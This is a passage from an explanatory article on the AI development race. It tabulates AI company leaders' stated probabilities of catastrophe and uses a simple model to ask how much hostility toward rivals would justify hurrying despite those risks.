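| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilization, including from misuse or conflict |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | No figure; fairly high | Human extinction, though he expected people to prevent it |
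| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No figure; above zero | Disaster from advanced AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go very badly |

These figures cover the risk from every developer and, in Amodei's case, from misuse by other people, so none of them isolates the risk from the speaker's own company. They also don't show how much the risk would fall if that company were more careful, which is the estimate a race model requires.

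### Does a 25% risk imply extreme enmity?

In the earlier example, haste raised a developer's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and the developer chose it only when the risk of disaster from its own hasty win was below *e*/3. A leader who put that risk at 25% and still hurried would need an enmity (*e*) above 0.75, and would rather run a 70% risk of disaster than let the rival win safely. It is hard to believe that companies are this hostile when they test each other's models and rent each other computing power.

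Money alone doesn't seem to justify so much enmity either. Suppose that a company worth $1.5 trillion would gain another $1 trillion by winning. If a rival won and the company kept its present value, it would have $1.5 trillion instead of $2.5 trillion, which gives an enmity of 0.4. If the rival's victory also destroyed half of the company's existing business, enmity would be 0.7. The first figure would fall to about 0.03 if the owners also counted a year of American output among the losses from a disaster. These are estimates for imaginary shareholders, and a leader who feared a dictatorship might be far more hostile.

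A more likely explanation is that the leaders' 25% means something other than the risk in the formula. Let *c* be the risk from the developer's own win if it is careful, *d* the risk if it is hasty, and *m* the risk if the rival wins. Haste then pays when

0.6(1 − *d*) − 0.4(1 − *c*) > 0.2(1 − *m*)(1 − *e*).

The table keeps *d* at 25% and changes the other beliefs.

| What the leader believes | Enmity needed to hurry |
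|---|---|
| Care removes all risk, and the rival's win would be safe | Above 0.75 |
| Care still leaves a 20% risk, and the rival's win would be safe | Above 0.35 |
| Care removes all risk, but the rival's win carries a 50% risk | Above 0.5 |
| The risk is 25% whoever wins, with or without care | Anything above 0 |

A leader with hardly any hostility would still hurry if slowing down would make nobody safer. Altman's 2015 email comes close to this view. He thought nobody could stop AI and that the main question was who would build it. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states might build AI first also implies that stopping unilaterally would not remove the danger.

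Leaders may also think that their own victory would be safer than a rival's. Anthropic's argument for continuing when others do depends on this belief. At least some leaders who believe it about their own companies must be wrong. And the probability a leader gives in an interview, where a wrong answer has no penalty, may not be the one they act on. The pauses of 2026 suggest that Amodei and Altman take the danger seriously enough to accept some delay, but the pauses were too short to show how probable either man thinks it is.

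Researchers have measured public leads fairly well but can estimate the prize only within a wide range. They have measured how ordinary people feel about the rival country and how likely AI researchers think extinction is, but neither group decides how fast to build. The only evidence of how much risk the leaders see is a few remarks, and nobody has measured their enmity. A confidential survey could ask executives and officials how much risk haste adds to their own project, how dangerous a named rival's victory would be, and what risk they would accept to prevent that rival from winning safely.
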